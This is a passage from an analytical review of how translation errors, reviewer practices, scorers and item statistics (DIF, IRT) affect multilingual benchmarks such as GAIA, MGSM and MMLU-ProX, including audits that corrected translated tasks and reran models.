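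Double translation helps mainly because the reconciler can look for errors where the two versions differ. Suppose an English phrase has two readings, and each translator has a 10% chance of picking the wrong one. If they choose independently, both go wrong only 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). They disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9), and the reconciler then sees both readings. Having a French source also helps because some details that are ambiguous in English, such as whether a patient is male or female, are clear in French.

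Double translation is less useful when the target language creates the ambiguity. Two translators would probably both write the natural Mandarin for "my contact", which could also mean several people, so comparing their versions would not reveal the ambiguity.

The translators also have to keep the items equally difficult, and preserving their meaning doesn't guarantee that. If an English question repeats a word from the passage, pupils can find the answer by looking for that word. Arffman points out that the question becomes harder if the translation uses a synonym in one of the two places, because pupils then have to connect the two words. Older language models lost points on XNLI for much the same reason, when translators used two different words for one English word.

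Countries don't always follow the recommended procedure. Finland produced only one translation for PISA. Two more translators revised it in turn, and in 2000 they checked it almost entirely against the English version. TIMSS, a rival test of mathematics and science, requires only one translation. A reviewer then checks it, and an outside verifier grades each translation problem from 1 (a serious error) to 4 (an acceptable adaptation). Arffman lists inadequate revision and lack of time among the common problems, and found very little research on any of this. So the case for double translation rests more on good reasoning and long practice than on experiments.

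### High marks for machine-translated tasks

*MAPS* covers four sets of agent tasks, including GAIA, in English and 11 other languages. Google Translate drafted each translation. A language model then improved the draft, or replaced it if it failed an automatic adequacy check.

Native speakers who also knew English checked about a quarter of the translations, 200 per language, including 50 from GAIA. They read the English and the translation, then rated adequacy (how well the translation kept the meaning), fluency and formatting from 1 to 5. They also noted whether the task was still answerable. They were told not to correct anything.

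Across the four sets, adequacy averaged 4.47 and fluency 4.60, and the reviewers judged 94.4% of the translations answerable. The GAIA translations scored slightly lower, with 4.21 for adequacy, 4.41 for fluency and 93% answerable. The team planted errors to test the reviewers, who reliably caught them. Many translated benchmarks get a less careful check.

*MAPS* then used the ratings to interpret the gap between English and other languages on GAIA. Its agent solved 47.4% of the tasks in English and an average of 35.8% in the other languages. Translating the tasks back into English before giving them to the agent raised the average to 42%. *MAPS* considered this rise consistent with the roughly 6% of translations that reviewers had found unanswerable, and concluded that translation alone could not explain the gap.

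That conclusion doesn't follow, because translating a faulty task back into English doesn't restore a condition that the first translation lost or correct a wrong answer key. The 42% therefore still includes failures caused by the translation.

### The audit of the same tasks

GAIA-v2-LILT is a corrected version of these GAIA translations in five languages, with 165 tasks in each. Kim and colleagues reviewed every task, in three stages:

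1. Scripts checked that the text was in the right language, that it did not contain the answer, and that numbers, web addresses and other fixed terms had survived.
2. Language models gave yes-or-no verdicts on four separate points: fluency, adequacy, cultural fit, and whether the question and the answer key still matched.
3. A bilingual linguist corrected the task with these results on screen, and ticked a box for each kind of problem that applied. A second linguist and a machine learning researcher then reviewed the work.

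Each linguist had a one-to-one training call beforehand, with an emphasis on making sure that tasks both worked and read well. The linguists also had to check that tasks were about as difficult as the English ones, for example by searching the web in the target language.

The bilingual readers changed between 81% and 100% of the tasks, depending on the language. In Hindi they changed every task and 55% of the words. Three models then attempted the old and new versions with the same agent software. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved before and after the audit.

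| Language | Tasks changed | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 84.8% | 32.1 → 47.3 | 34.6 → 52.1 | 32.1 → 49.1 |
| German | 81.2% | 47.3 → 63.6 | 49.7 → 66.7 | 49.7 → 66.7 |
| Hindi | 100% | 34.6 → 60.0 | 38.2 → 63.6 | 29.7 → 62.4 |
| Korean | 92.1% | 33.3 → 62.4 | 34.6 → 64.8 | 33.3 → 58.8 |
| Portuguese | 87.9% | 47.3 → 58.2 | 48.5 → 65.5 | 49.1 → 63.0 |
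| English | None | 66.7 | 73.9 | 79.4 |

All 15 scores rose after the audit. Averaged over the five languages, the audit removed 70% of GPT-5.4's score gap, 65% of Gemini's and 52% of Claude's, so more than half of the models' apparent weakness in other languages on the uncorrected tasks came from the test.

The rest of the gap may not come from model errors. Attached files such as images and recordings stayed in English. Nobody ran an agent during the review, so some tasks may still fail for technical reasons, such as a search tool that can't reach the page with the answer.

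Kim and colleagues found that Gemini's result flipped more often on tasks flagged for a mismatch between question and answer key (67.9%) than on those flagged for fluency (40.6%), the most common problem. It flipped about half the time on tasks flagged for culture, adequacy or difficulty.

The linguists corrected all of a task's problems together, so these rates are only correlational. The order is still plausible, because a correct agent always fails when the answer key is wrong but doesn't always fail when the wording is awkward. Correcting one kind of problem at a time would show whether the order is right.

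More seriously, some of the corrected tasks are really new tasks. One GAIA question is about returning bottles for money on an American road trip. The Korean version now has Korean roads, metric units, a Korean recycling scheme and a later date. Kim and colleagues argue that a literal translation could lead the agent to translate the task back into English and solve the American problem. That may be true, but the agent now has to solve a different problem using different web pages. If those pages are easier to find, the score rises for reasons unrelated to translation errors. The linguists tried to keep the difficulty equal, but they relied only on judgement. Translating the new Korean tasks into English and testing the agent on those versions would show how well they succeeded.

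All three researchers work for LILT, which sells this kind of review, so their employer stands to gain from a large effect. They have published the corrected tasks and the code, and the gains are too large and too consistent to dismiss because of this conflict of interest.

### Why the ratings missed so much

More than 80% of the tasks needed changes, so a random sample of 50 would include about 40 or more of those tasks. Bad luck in sampling is therefore not the explanation.

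The edit rate partly reflects the stricter standard of the second team's linguists. They changed formal German to informal and American settings to local ones, and a task that needed only such changes could fairly get a 4 or 5 for adequacy. The edit rate alone therefore doesn't prove the ratings wrong.

Unanswerable tasks probably do not account for all of the improvement in scores after the audit. The first team's reviewers judged 8% of a 50-task sample of Hindi GAIA unanswerable, which would be about 13 of the full 165 tasks. Claude solved 54 more Hindi tasks after the audit than before. Because the sample was small, the true share of unanswerable tasks could plausibly have been as high as 19%, but that would still be only about 32 tasks.

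The most likely reason is that the reviewers never saw the answer keys. *MAPS* translated the keys along with the tasks, but gave reviewers a sheet with columns only for the English task and its translation. A reviewer who judged the question about Cuba's Olympic code answerable was right, but could not have known that the Arabic key was "lion cub".

A Japanese task that the team published as an example of a successful translation has the same limitation. It asks for the surname of a veterinarian mentioned in some chemistry exercises. The reviewer gave the translation 5 for adequacy and 4 for fluency, called the task answerable, and objected only to the word for "compiled". But the scorer accepts only answers that match the key, which the reviewer did not have. A correct answer could fail if the key has the surname in Latin letters and the agent writes it in Japanese script.

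The reviewers could also see the English, which makes a vague translation easier to understand, and they did not have to solve the tasks. GAIA tasks can take several searches and some calculation, so reviewers who marked a task "answerable" were giving an impression.

Averages hide a good deal too. An adequacy score of 4.2 could mean that most translations have small flaws. It could also mean that 80% are perfect and 20% have lost their meaning entirely:

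0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2.

A test with the second set of translations would be far worse, yet the average is the same.

Reviewers can also show fluency bias, the tendency to assume that well-written text is correct. LILT's *Beyond Translation* (2026), a post on the company's blog, describes reviewers who approve "fluent hallucinations", translations with perfect grammar that no longer work as tasks. The audit used tick boxes partly to prevent this, by making linguists consider each kind of problem separately.

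The two reviews provide some indirect evidence of the bias. Of the five languages, Korean had the highest GAIA ratings in the first review, with 4.84 for fluency and 4.49 for adequacy, yet its scores rose by 25 to 30 points in the audit. Portuguese and Arabic had the lowest adequacy ratings, 3.93 and 3.54, and gained only 11 to 18 points. The three languages with the best adequacy ratings (Korean, Hindi and German) also gained the most on average, in the same order, so the ratings would have been a poor guide to which language to repair first. With only five languages, this pattern could be chance, and each language had its own reviewers, who may have been more or less generous.

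The data in *MAPS* gave reason for caution. As mentioned earlier, only answerability helped to predict an agent's success, and it did so weakly. For each task, *MAPS* calculated how often a language in which the agent succeeded had a higher rating than one in which it failed. Guessing would give 0.5. Answerability scored 0.62, adequacy 0.51 and fluency 0.49.

### What a correction rate measures

Teams that ask reviewers to rewrite items often report how many items the reviewers changed. This count depends at least as much on the reviewers and their instructions as on the number of translation errors, so it is not a reliable error rate.

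*PLURAMATH* (Hämmerl, Dementieva and colleagues, 2026) extended the PolyMath problems to 18 more languages. Native speakers with degrees in mathematics or computer science checked machine drafts of all 500 problems in each language. They revised 427 problems in Polish, 27 in Greek and 126 in Amharic, even though Polish has far more digital text than Amharic. DeepL produced both the Polish and Greek drafts from English. It is unlikely to be 16 times worse at Polish, so the Polish reviewer probably changed things that the Greek reviewers let pass.

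Revision rates for Hindi vary even more. The LILT linguists changed all 165 of their Hindi tasks, while the one Hindi reviewer for PluraMath revised fewer than 10 of 500 problems. The material and the translation systems were different, and math problems contain less prose to improve. Even so, a range from under 2% to 100% in one language reflects differences in the reviews more than the quality of machine translation into Hindi.

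*MGSM-Pro* (Xu, Uemura and colleagues, 2026) reports the most misleading correction rates. It is a version of MGSM in which a program can change the names and numbers in each problem. Native speakers corrected 4.4% of the items in Chinese, 7.6% in French and 9.2% in Japanese, but 72.4% in Swahili and between 67% and 71% in Amharic, Igbo, Yoruba and Twi. These rates seem to measure how badly machines translate into African languages, and the main text describes the items as translated by Gemini 2.0 Flash.

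The instructions in the appendix describe a labeling task instead. Gemini received the English problem, with labels around the names and numbers that could change, and the existing translation from MGSM or its African counterpart, AfriMGSM. It had to insert the same labels into that translation without changing the wording. The reviewers then checked for missing, extra or misplaced labels. In Swahili, therefore, Gemini mostly had trouble labeling sentences that a professional had already translated, so the 72.4% is not a rate of translation errors, whether machine or human.

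The reviewers also had instructions to keep the original wording. If one of MGSM's human translators had dropped a "not", a reviewer could have corrected every label in the problem and still left the translation error in place.

### How many items to read

Reviewing every translation is expensive, so large benchmarks review only a sample. *MMLU-ProX* (Xuan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used Claude Sonnet 3.7 to translate 11,829 difficult exam questions into 28 languages. It used the same model to critique and revise the translations, then used OpenAI models to check them for serious discrepancies.

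For 15 of the languages, two professional translators rated the accuracy, fluency and completeness of 280 questions, 20 from each of 14 disciplines. If both scored a discipline below 3 on any of these measures, the team retranslated the whole discipline into that language. Only law in Yoruba needed this. In the published results, average accuracy ratings range from 4.06 in Yoruba to 4.90 in Korean.

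Two translators rated each of the 280 questions in each of 15 languages. The 8,400 ratings took just over 400 hours, or about three minutes each. In that time a translator had to read a question with up to ten answer options in two languages and score it on three scales, which left no time to work out the answer.

The retranslation rule can catch a discipline that is badly translated throughout, but it won't catch scattered faults. If one question out of 20 gets a 1 and the rest get a 5, the discipline's average is still 4.8.

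The chance that a sample includes any faulty items is easy to calculate. If a share *q* of the items is faulty and the team picks *n* at random from a large test, the probability that the sample contains at least one is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If 2% of a test's items are faulty, a team that reviews a random sample of 50 has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) of seeing at least one faulty item. To raise that chance to 95%, it would need to review 149.

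These figures hold only if reviewers recognise every fault they read. If they recognise half, *q* is effectively 1%. The chance of finding at least one fault in a sample of 50 then drops to 39%, and the sample needed for 95% confidence doubles to 299.

This affects the statistical argument in *MAPS* that a systematic error in more than about 2% of the translations would almost certainly have been found in some 2,000 reviews. That is right for an error spread over all the languages and tasks, if reviewers can recognise it. But only 50 translations of GAIA tasks were reviewed in each language, so the chance of finding an error confined to those tasks in one language, at the same 2% rate, is 64%. Sample size makes no difference for errors in the answer keys, because the reviewers didn't see them.

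A clean sample is weaker evidence than it sounds. If 50 items turn up no faults, the true rate could still be nearly 6%. In a test like MGSM, with 250 items, that is about 14 faulty items, or almost 6 points, which is more than the whole score gap for many strong models. (The exact limit for a test that small is slightly lower, because the sample covers a fifth of it.)

Reviewing a sample of the questions can't repair a test either. If 2% of the questions in MMLU-ProX were faulty, each language would have about 237 faulty questions. A sample of 280 would contain only five or six of them, and correcting those would barely change the score.

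### What to ask, and of whom

To support claims about small score gaps, a review needs at least two kinds of reader. The first is a native speaker of the target language who knows the subject and has not seen the English original. This person solves the translated item and says whether it could mean anything else. If their answer differs from the answer key, either the translation changed a condition in the item or the key is wrong.

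Having one reader solve an item often isn't enough to detect an ambiguity. If 30% of native speakers would interpret the item the second way, one reader has a 30% chance of revealing the ambiguity. With three readers, the chance that at least one does so is 66% (1 − 0.7³).

The second kind of reader is bilingual and sees the source, the translation, the key, the solvers' answers and the scoring rules. This reader works out why an answer differs from the key and corrects whatever is at fault. The translation should be read alone first, because nobody can judge it without the source's influence after seeing the English. The reviewer should also record corrections that change the answer separately from those that only improve the style, so that the correction rate can be interpreted.

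Solving an agent task may take an hour or more. The first reader can save time by instead writing down what they would search for or do, and what form the answer should take. In the task about deleting "my contact", a Mandarin speaker who wrote "delete the American contacts" would have revealed the problem without having to do the task on a phone.

Full review is practical only for small tests. If two solvers and one bilingual reviewer each spend ten minutes on a problem, MGSM's 250 problems would take 125 hours per language, and MMLU's 14,000 questions would take 7,000. For a large test, a sensible compromise is to review every question in a fixed subset and measure the score gap there. MMLU-ProX already has a short version with 658 questions, which would take about 330 hours per language. The smaller sample makes scores less precise, and a score of 90% on 658 questions has a margin of error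 of about 2 points.

None of these teams has tried the whole procedure or compared different kinds of review on the same items under controlled conditions. There is some evidence that subject knowledge helps. While checking and then testing their translations, Hämmerl and colleagues found wrong answers in PolyMath's English original as well as errors in its existing translations. A reviewer who only rated the prose would have had no reason to question the English answers.

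## Items whose difficulty shifts between languages

Reviewing a whole test takes hundreds or thousands of hours, so it helps to know which items to read first. Educational testers have long chosen them by checking test-takers' answers for differential item functioning (DIF). An item shows DIF when it is harder or easier in one language than expected for test-takers of equal ability. Developers can check for this without a translator, using only results they already have. However, an item can show DIF for many reasons besides mistranslation.

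### Comparing test-takers of equal ability

Suppose pupils who take a test in French average 80% and pupils who take it in Finnish average 60%. If 80% of the French group and 60% of the Finnish group solve a particular item, the difference is no evidence against the item, because it matches the difference on the whole test. The Finnish group may simply know less about the subject. But if only 20% of the Finnish group solve the item, their lower ability can't be the whole explanation, because it would lead us to expect about 60%.

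One way to allow for ability is to compare people with the same total score. Allalouf, Hambleton and Sireci (1999) did this in *Identifying the Causes of DIF in Translated Verbal Items* with the Mantel-Haenszel method, which groups test-takers by total score and compares the two languages within each group. If French and Finnish pupils who scored 30 out of 50 perform very differently on one item, and the same happens in the other groups, the item shows DIF.

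DIF can only show that an item's difficulty has shifted relative to other items, so it cannot detect a poor translation that makes every item equally harder. In that case the Finnish pupils' totals would fall too, and they would look like less able pupils taking a fair test.

### Shifts in exams taken by people

Allalouf and colleagues compared the Hebrew and Russian versions of verbal reasoning items from Israel's university entrance test. They found differential item functioning (DIF) in 34% of the items, including 65% of the analogies, most of which were easier in Russian, and 45% of the sentence completions. A panel of translators suggested that the main causes were changes in word difficulty, item format, cultural relevance and content.

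Of these, only a change in content is clearly a translation error. A Russian word can correctly translate a Hebrew one but be more common, which makes the item easier. In cApStAn's interview *Translatability of test items and challenges in scoring and equating adapted tests*, Allalouf explains that an analogy item has only about ten words, so the difficulty of each one matters. In a long reading passage, a single word has little influence.

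In *Equivalence of item difficulties across national versions of the PIRLS and PISA*, Grisay, Gonzalez and Monseur studied two international school reading tests, using 47 national versions of PISA 2000 and 43 of PIRLS 2001, which tests children of about ten. An item's difficulty in a national version differed from its international value by an average of 0.33 logits in PISA and 0.39 in PIRLS. A logit is a unit of difficulty, and making an item a third of a logit harder lowers a 50% chance of success to about 42%. In PISA, the average difference was 0.43 logits for versions in languages outside the Indo-European family, such as Japanese and Indonesian, and 0.32 for the others.

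Some of these shifts in difficulty would have happened without translation. When Grisay and colleagues compared Australia's states and territories, which all used the same English test, they found an average shift of about 0.15 logits. They attributed most of it to small samples and some cultural variation.

Comparing countries that share a language might separate the effects of translation from those of culture, but the results conflict. In PISA, item difficulty differed by 0.15 logits on average among the German-speaking countries, which adapted one shared translation, and by 0.30 among five Spanish-speaking countries, which made their own. In PIRLS, however, it differed by 0.29 logits among three countries that used a shared Russian version and by only 0.17 between Argentina and Colombia, which translated independently.

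The largest shift in PIRLS, 0.63 logits, was in Belize, which used the English source version with some local adaptations. English is not the first language of most pupils there, and Grisay and colleagues suggest this as the reason. In *Improving Second Language Proficiency Assessment*, Allalouf found something similar among Arabic and Russian speakers who took the same untranslated test of Hebrew as a second language. DIF appeared in 42% of the items, a higher rate than between the Hebrew and Russian versions of the entrance test.

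These two results matter for language models because a small model reading Swahili is more like a pupil in Belize than a native speaker reading a bad translation.

### Putting two languages on one scale

Matching on total scores works well with thousands of test-takers. With about a hundred models, researchers more often use item response theory, which estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each item from the pattern of right and wrong answers. The simplest version, the one-parameter or Rasch model, gives the probability of a correct answer as

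P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty))).

Ability and difficulty are both in logits. When they are equal, the chance of success is 50%. If the item becomes 1.14 logits harder in translation and the ability stays the same, the chance falls to

1 / (1 + exp(1.14)) ≈ 24%.

The same shift in difficulty lowers a stronger test-taker's chance of success less. A model with a 90% chance of solving the original item would have a 74% chance of solving the translated one, and a model with a 99% chance would still have a 97% chance.

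The formula depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty doesn't change its output. If a researcher fits the model separately to the English and Swahili results, each fit has its own arbitrary zero, so the two sets of difficulties aren't comparable.

Anchor items solve this problem. These are items that the researcher assumes have not shifted. Suppose the anchors have an average difficulty of −0.5 in English and 0.7 in Swahili. The assumption implies that the whole Swahili scale sits 1.2 logits higher, because the models are weaker in Swahili or because of where the fit happened to put its zero. If another item goes from −0.2 in English to 2.14 in Swahili, the raw difference is 2.34, and the shift that belongs to the item is

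2.34 − 1.2 = 1.14.

PISA links its languages in a similar way. The OECD holds the difficulties of common items equal across groups, then checks how well each item fits in each language within each country.

The result is only as reliable as the anchors. If translation had made every anchor half a logit harder, the calculation would underestimate the models' ability in Swahili by half a logit and make every other item look half a logit easier than it is.

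### A hundred small models on MGSM and MMLU

In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) applied this method to translated benchmarks. They tested 102 models on MGSM in 11 languages and 103 models on 400 items of Global MMLU in seven languages. All were open, instruction-tuned models with fewer than 20 billion parameters.

They fitted the one-parameter model separately in each language. To choose anchors, they ranked the items by difficulty in every language and took the quarter whose ranks varied least. For MGSM, this gave 63 anchors and left 187 items to test. An item counted as shifted if its difficulty differed from its difficulty in English by more than chance would explain, after a correction meant to keep false alarms to about 5% of flagged items.

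On average, 48.3% of the tested MGSM items had shifted. The rate ranged from 34% to 63%, with Swahili and Telugu tied for the highest. The average size of the shift across all the tested items, ignoring its direction, was 1.14 logits, the figure in the example above. On MMLU, 31.8% of the items had shifted, but most languages were well below this average:

| Language | MMLU items that shifted | Average size of shift (logits) |
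|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 21.0% | 1.05 |
| French | 22.4% | 1.12 |
| German | 25.3% | 1.33 |
| Chinese | 26.1% | 1.42 |
| Japanese | 26.6% | 1.41 |
| Swahili | 69.1% | 2.67 |

The 48.3% rate excludes the 63 most stable items. Even if none of those shifted, the rate for all of MGSM would still be about 36%.

Dhar and colleagues describe the shifts as "translation-induced" and conclude that specific items are unstable, rather than a language as a whole. They suggest checking items individually before retranslating or removing any. The evidence for item-specific shifts is good, but the evidence that translation caused them is much weaker, because nobody read the flagged items to see what was wrong with them.

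### Most of the flagged items can be answered

The Swahili rate of 63.1% means that 118 of the 187 tested MGSM items were flagged. When Peter and colleagues tested GPT-5 on all 250 original Swahili items, it got only 12 wrong, so it gave the official answer to at least 106 of the 118 flagged items. It may have remembered some answers from English or guessed what a garbled question meant, but it is very unlikely to have done so for a hundred items.

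Results on MMLU support the same conclusion. In the Anthropic results given earlier, the best-scoring Claude model did almost as well on Global MMLU in Swahili as in English. If translation had left a large share of the 69% of items that shifted in difficulty in Swahili without a correct answer, no model could have scored so close to its English result.

So a typical flagged item is harder for small models but still answerable. Awkward translation could be one reason, and there are several others.

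The most obvious cause is missing vocabulary. A model with 7 billion parameters may have learned the Swahili for "apple" but not for "quilt", and will fail the quilt problem while managing the rest. That item shows differential item functioning (DIF) because it is harder for the model than its average Swahili ability would predict. By the reader test, this is a model error, because a Swahili speaker would understand the word. Missing vocabulary would also explain why DIF rates were highest in Swahili and Telugu, where small models have had the least text to learn from. Poor translation could also explain the pattern, but the Swahili version of Global MMLU is not a raw machine translation.

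Cultural familiarity is another possible cause, as it was in the Israeli exam. A model may have learned a fact about American history mainly from English text and fail to retrieve it when the question is in Japanese. But the humanities had the fewest shifted items, 23.5%, when they should have had the most if this were the main cause. Science, technology, engineering and mathematics had the most, 45.1%. This is also surprising because, in a separate analysis, Dhar and colleagues found that the order of items from easy to hard was more consistent across languages in science and medicine than in other subjects.

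Part of the explanation may be statistical. The test is most sensitive for items that about half the models solve. With 102 models, such an item needs a shift of roughly 0.6 logits to count as significant, while an item that 90% solve needs about 1 logit. If more of the science items were of medium difficulty for these models, more would be flagged for the same shift.

Scoring can also produce DIF. A scorer that rejects the French "2.000" makes items with large answers look harder in French than in English, even if the translations are perfect. Replacing the scorer alone raised GPT-5's French score on the original MGSM from 80% to 90%, a difference of 25 items. Dhar and colleagues used a different evaluation program, so their results may not have this fault, but they don't report checking for it.

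### Guessing, anchors and related models

The one-parameter model assumes that a very weak test-taker has almost no chance of success, but guessing on a four-option multiple-choice question succeeds 25% of the time. This mismatch alone can create shifts in estimated difficulty when models are much weaker in one language.

Suppose that 90% of the models solve an easy item in English and 30% solve a hard one. In Swahili most of them can barely read the questions and guess, so the rates are 40% and 28%. If we treat the average ability as zero and ignore differences between models, an item's difficulty is ln((1 − P)/P), where P is the share of models that solve it:

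| Item | English | Swahili | Raw shift | Shift minus the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | −2.20 | 0.41 | 2.60 | 1.25 |
| Hard | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.10 | −1.25 |

Both items seem to have shifted by more than a logit, in opposite directions, and both translations could be flawless. The success rates are invented, but this effect could explain much of the very high Swahili figure on MMLU. The effect matters less on MGSM, where a model has to produce a number and can rarely guess the right one.

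More complex models have a parameter for guessing. Dhar and colleagues fitted such a model for other purposes but tested for DIF only with the simplest model. They explain that testing individual items for shifts in the guessing parameter would take many more responses than they had.

Choosing anchors by their stability is also likely to select many items that nearly every model solves or nearly every model fails, because these stay near the top or bottom of the ranking in every language. Their difficulty is hard to estimate with precision, since almost all the answers are the same. Any error in the anchors' average difficulty shifts all 187 tested items together. Even 30 anchors checked by bilingual reviewers would be better.

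The 102 models are also not independent, because many small open models are variants of a few originals and tend to make the same mistakes. If the 102 models carried only as much information as 25 independent ones, the uncertainty would double, and an item that half of them solved would need a shift of about 1.2 logits instead of 0.6. That is more than the average shift on MGSM.

The PISA researchers could estimate from Australia's results roughly how much DIF to expect when nothing has changed. Researchers could easily make a similar baseline for models by rewording the English items without changing their meaning, giving both versions to the same models and counting how many items "shift". If 20% did, a rate of 21% in Spanish would be very weak evidence that translation had affected difficulty.

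### Items that stronger models get wrong

A different use of item statistics gives better evidence of a fault. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used 114 models to look for wrong answer keys in nearly 21,000 items from seven benchmarks, none of them translated. Stronger models match a correct key more often than weaker ones do, but they match a wrong key less often because they give the correct answer instead.

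For each item, Land and Bikel fitted one curve in which the chance of matching the answer key rises to 100% as a model's ability increases, and another in which it falls to zero. They ranked the items by how much better the falling curve fitted. Of the top 200, excluding items that were a matter of opinion, 95% had a wrong key. GPT-5.4 judged whether the keys were wrong by weighing the verdicts of several strong models, so the figure depends partly on the same kind of evidence as the ranking. A simpler method, counting how many of the ten strongest models missed the key, did nearly as well, at 91.5%.

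The same approach could separate model errors from translation errors, which DIF mixes together. If a Swahili item is hard because of a rare word, weak models will fail it and strong ones will solve it. In the German glasses problem, a stronger model is more likely to answer $50, which is correct for the German text but doesn't match the answer key. Both items could show the same shift in difficulty in Dhar and colleagues' test.

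Land and Bikel's method needs strong models, and the models they used had at most 20 billion parameters. The method also became less precise with fewer models. In the top 100 items, precision fell from 98% with the full set to 85% with 15 models and 71% with seven.

It would miss some translation errors too. Most strong models solved the German problem whose translation had the wrong weekday, so their answers would not reveal the error. It would also raise false alarms when strong models make the same tempting mistake, as many did in the problem about party bags. Land and Bikel treat a high rank as a reason to review the item, not as proof that the key is wrong.

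### Comparing the flags with known errors

Comparing the flagged MGSM items with the known errors would show directly what can be learned about translation from DIF. Dhar and colleagues did not do this, and nobody else seems to have published such a comparison. It wouldn't be difficult, because Dhar and colleagues' code is public and Google Research's *MGSM-Rev2*, the corrected test that Peter and colleagues released, includes a file listing the questions replaced in each language.

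Before any comparison, a bilingual reader would have to pick out the replacements on the list that corrected a change of meaning, since many only made a question clearer. The comparison should leave out problems that were already ambiguous in English, because an ambiguity that causes equal trouble in both languages produces no DIF. It should also use only the flagged items that became harder, since an error that changes the answer should make the official answer harder to reach.

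A high flag rate limits what the comparison could show. Suppose 20 of the 187 tested Swahili items are mistranslated. If the flags were unrelated to translation, about 13 of the 20 would still be flagged, because 63% of all the items are. If all 20 were flagged, that would be good evidence of a link, but the other 98 flagged items would be correctly translated. A reviewer could then find all 20 by reading the 118 flagged items instead of all 187. Starting with the largest shifts might save more time, if mistranslations cause larger shifts than rare words do.

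The list of replacements is also incomplete. Peter and colleagues mostly looked at items that a majority of strong models had failed, so the list leaves out errors that didn't prevent those models from answering correctly. A flagged item that isn't on the list may still be mistranslated. To estimate how often, bilingual readers could check 30 flagged and 30 unflagged items from outside the list, without knowing which were flagged. At half an hour of reading and solving per item, that would take about 30 hours for each language.

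## Correcting the items and testing again

Item statistics can show which items are harder in one language, but not why. A more direct test is to apply the repair test to the whole benchmark by correcting the translations and giving them to the same model again. If the model, the prompt and the scorer stay the same, any lasting change in the score comes from the new wording.

Some answers will change from wrong to right and others from right to wrong, so the effect on a test of *N* items is

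(answers that became right − answers that became wrong) / *N*.

If 20 of MGSM's 250 answers become right and 5 become wrong, the score rises by 15/250, or 6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4 points (2 × √25 / 250). As with a single item, the old version needs a second run too.

### How the MGSM team repaired the items

Peter and colleagues tested 11 models on the original MGSM, then looked for faulty items. Checking every item by hand would have been slow and expensive, so they used a partly automatic procedure:

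1. Find the translated questions that a majority of strong models answered wrongly.
2. Retranslate each one with Gemini 2.5 Pro.
3. Have Gemini check that the new version keeps all the relevant facts.
4. Give the new version to the models, to see whether they can now solve it.
5. If they can't, repeat the process, or reword the English question if it seems ambiguous.

The team reworded the items by hand with Gemini's help, then ran all 11 models on the corrected test. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash classify the changes. Most made a question clearer, and the next most common type corrected wrong values, so much of the repair had little to do with translation errors in the strict sense.

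They also replaced the scorer. The new one takes the last number in the reply, drops a final ",00" or ".00", and deletes any remaining commas, dots and spaces. It would turn 12.5 into 125, but it works on MGSM because the answers are whole numbers. The team say anyone using it for another test should revise it first.

### French from 80.0% to 98.4%

GPT-5's French results show why the items and the scorer need separate tests:

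| Items | Scorer | English | French | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 97.6% | 80.0% | 17.6 |
| New | Old | 99.6% | 88.0% | 11.6 |
| Old | New | 97.6% | 90.0% | 7.6 |
| New | New | 99.6% | 98.4% | 1.2 |

The new items raised the French score by 8.0 points with the old scorer and 8.4 with the new one. These gains are almost the same, so hardly any French failures were due to both the old item and the old scorer, unlike Gemma's failures in Bengali.

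The gap narrowed by 16.4 points. The new scorer accounts for 10.0 points and the new items for only 6.4, because the reworded questions also raised the English score by 2.0. If the items are changed first, they account for 6.0. So most of this gap, the best-known example of one attributed to bad translation, came from how numbers are written in French.

The effect of the new items is easier to isolate in German, because the new scorer did not change any model's German score. The new items raised all 11 German scores by 4.8 to 6.8 points, while English scores rose by only 0.8 to 3.6 points.

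On the corrected test, the gap between a model's best and worst languages is 1.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1.6 for GPT-5 and 2.0 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. English isn't the best language for any of them.

### What remains for weaker models

Correcting the items did not close every score gap. The table shows some of the largest remaining gaps, in points, with GPT-5's gap in French for comparison.

| Model and language | Original test and scorer | Corrected test and scorer |
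|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, French | 17.6 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek V3, Telugu | 12.4 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5 Nano, Telugu | 17.6 | 7.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B, Swahili | 13.2 | 12.0 |
| GPT OSS 20B, Swahili | 22.0 | 18.4 |

GPT OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, scores 99.6% in English but only 81.2% in Swahili on the corrected test. It fails 47 Swahili items, while GPT-5 fails four. GPT-5 therefore solved at least 43 of those 47 with the same wording, so the translation probably didn't cause most of GPT OSS 20B's failures.

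A few could still be the translator's fault, because awkward Swahili that strong models can see through would have stayed in the test.

Peter and colleagues suggest that weaker models are limited by their ability to reason across languages, or by how little training text they had in some languages. Their corrected test is still useful for measuring these limits.

### Repairing until the models succeed

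This procedure makes high scores almost inevitable, because an item counted as repaired only once the models could solve it. As the team say, this guarantees that the items can be solved, but high scores on such a test are not independent evidence that strong models have no trouble with the language.

The procedure has no step in which a Swahili speaker decides whether the old translation was wrong, so it can change questions that were correct. For example, most models might fail a correctly translated question because it contains a rare Swahili word they don't know. If Gemini retranslates it with a more common word and the models then pass, the test no longer detects a real weakness in their Swahili.

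The repair also caught only translation errors that made models fail. If a translation gave away the answer, the models passed and nobody checked it. The repair likewise missed errors that most models could work around, such as the wrong weekday in German.

Luck can't explain much of the improvement. Some failed items will pass on a second try even if their wording hasn't changed, but the team reran the whole test, and models that probably weren't used to select the items improved too. The paper doesn't list the strong models used for selection, but elsewhere it names Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek R1 as the four leading ones. Gemma 3 12B, a much smaller model, gained 6.4 points in German, exactly as much as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

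That argument doesn't rule out easier wording, which would help every model. Gemini wrote the new versions, and the 25-model experiment suggested that models may find a language model's translations easier than human ones. Peter and colleagues address the narrower concern that Gemini's translations might favour Gemini. They think the effect is negligible because all strong models solve nearly every item. The gains support this view. In Japanese, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 8.0 points, Claude Sonnet 4.5 8.4 and GPT-5 8.8.

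### The changed English questions

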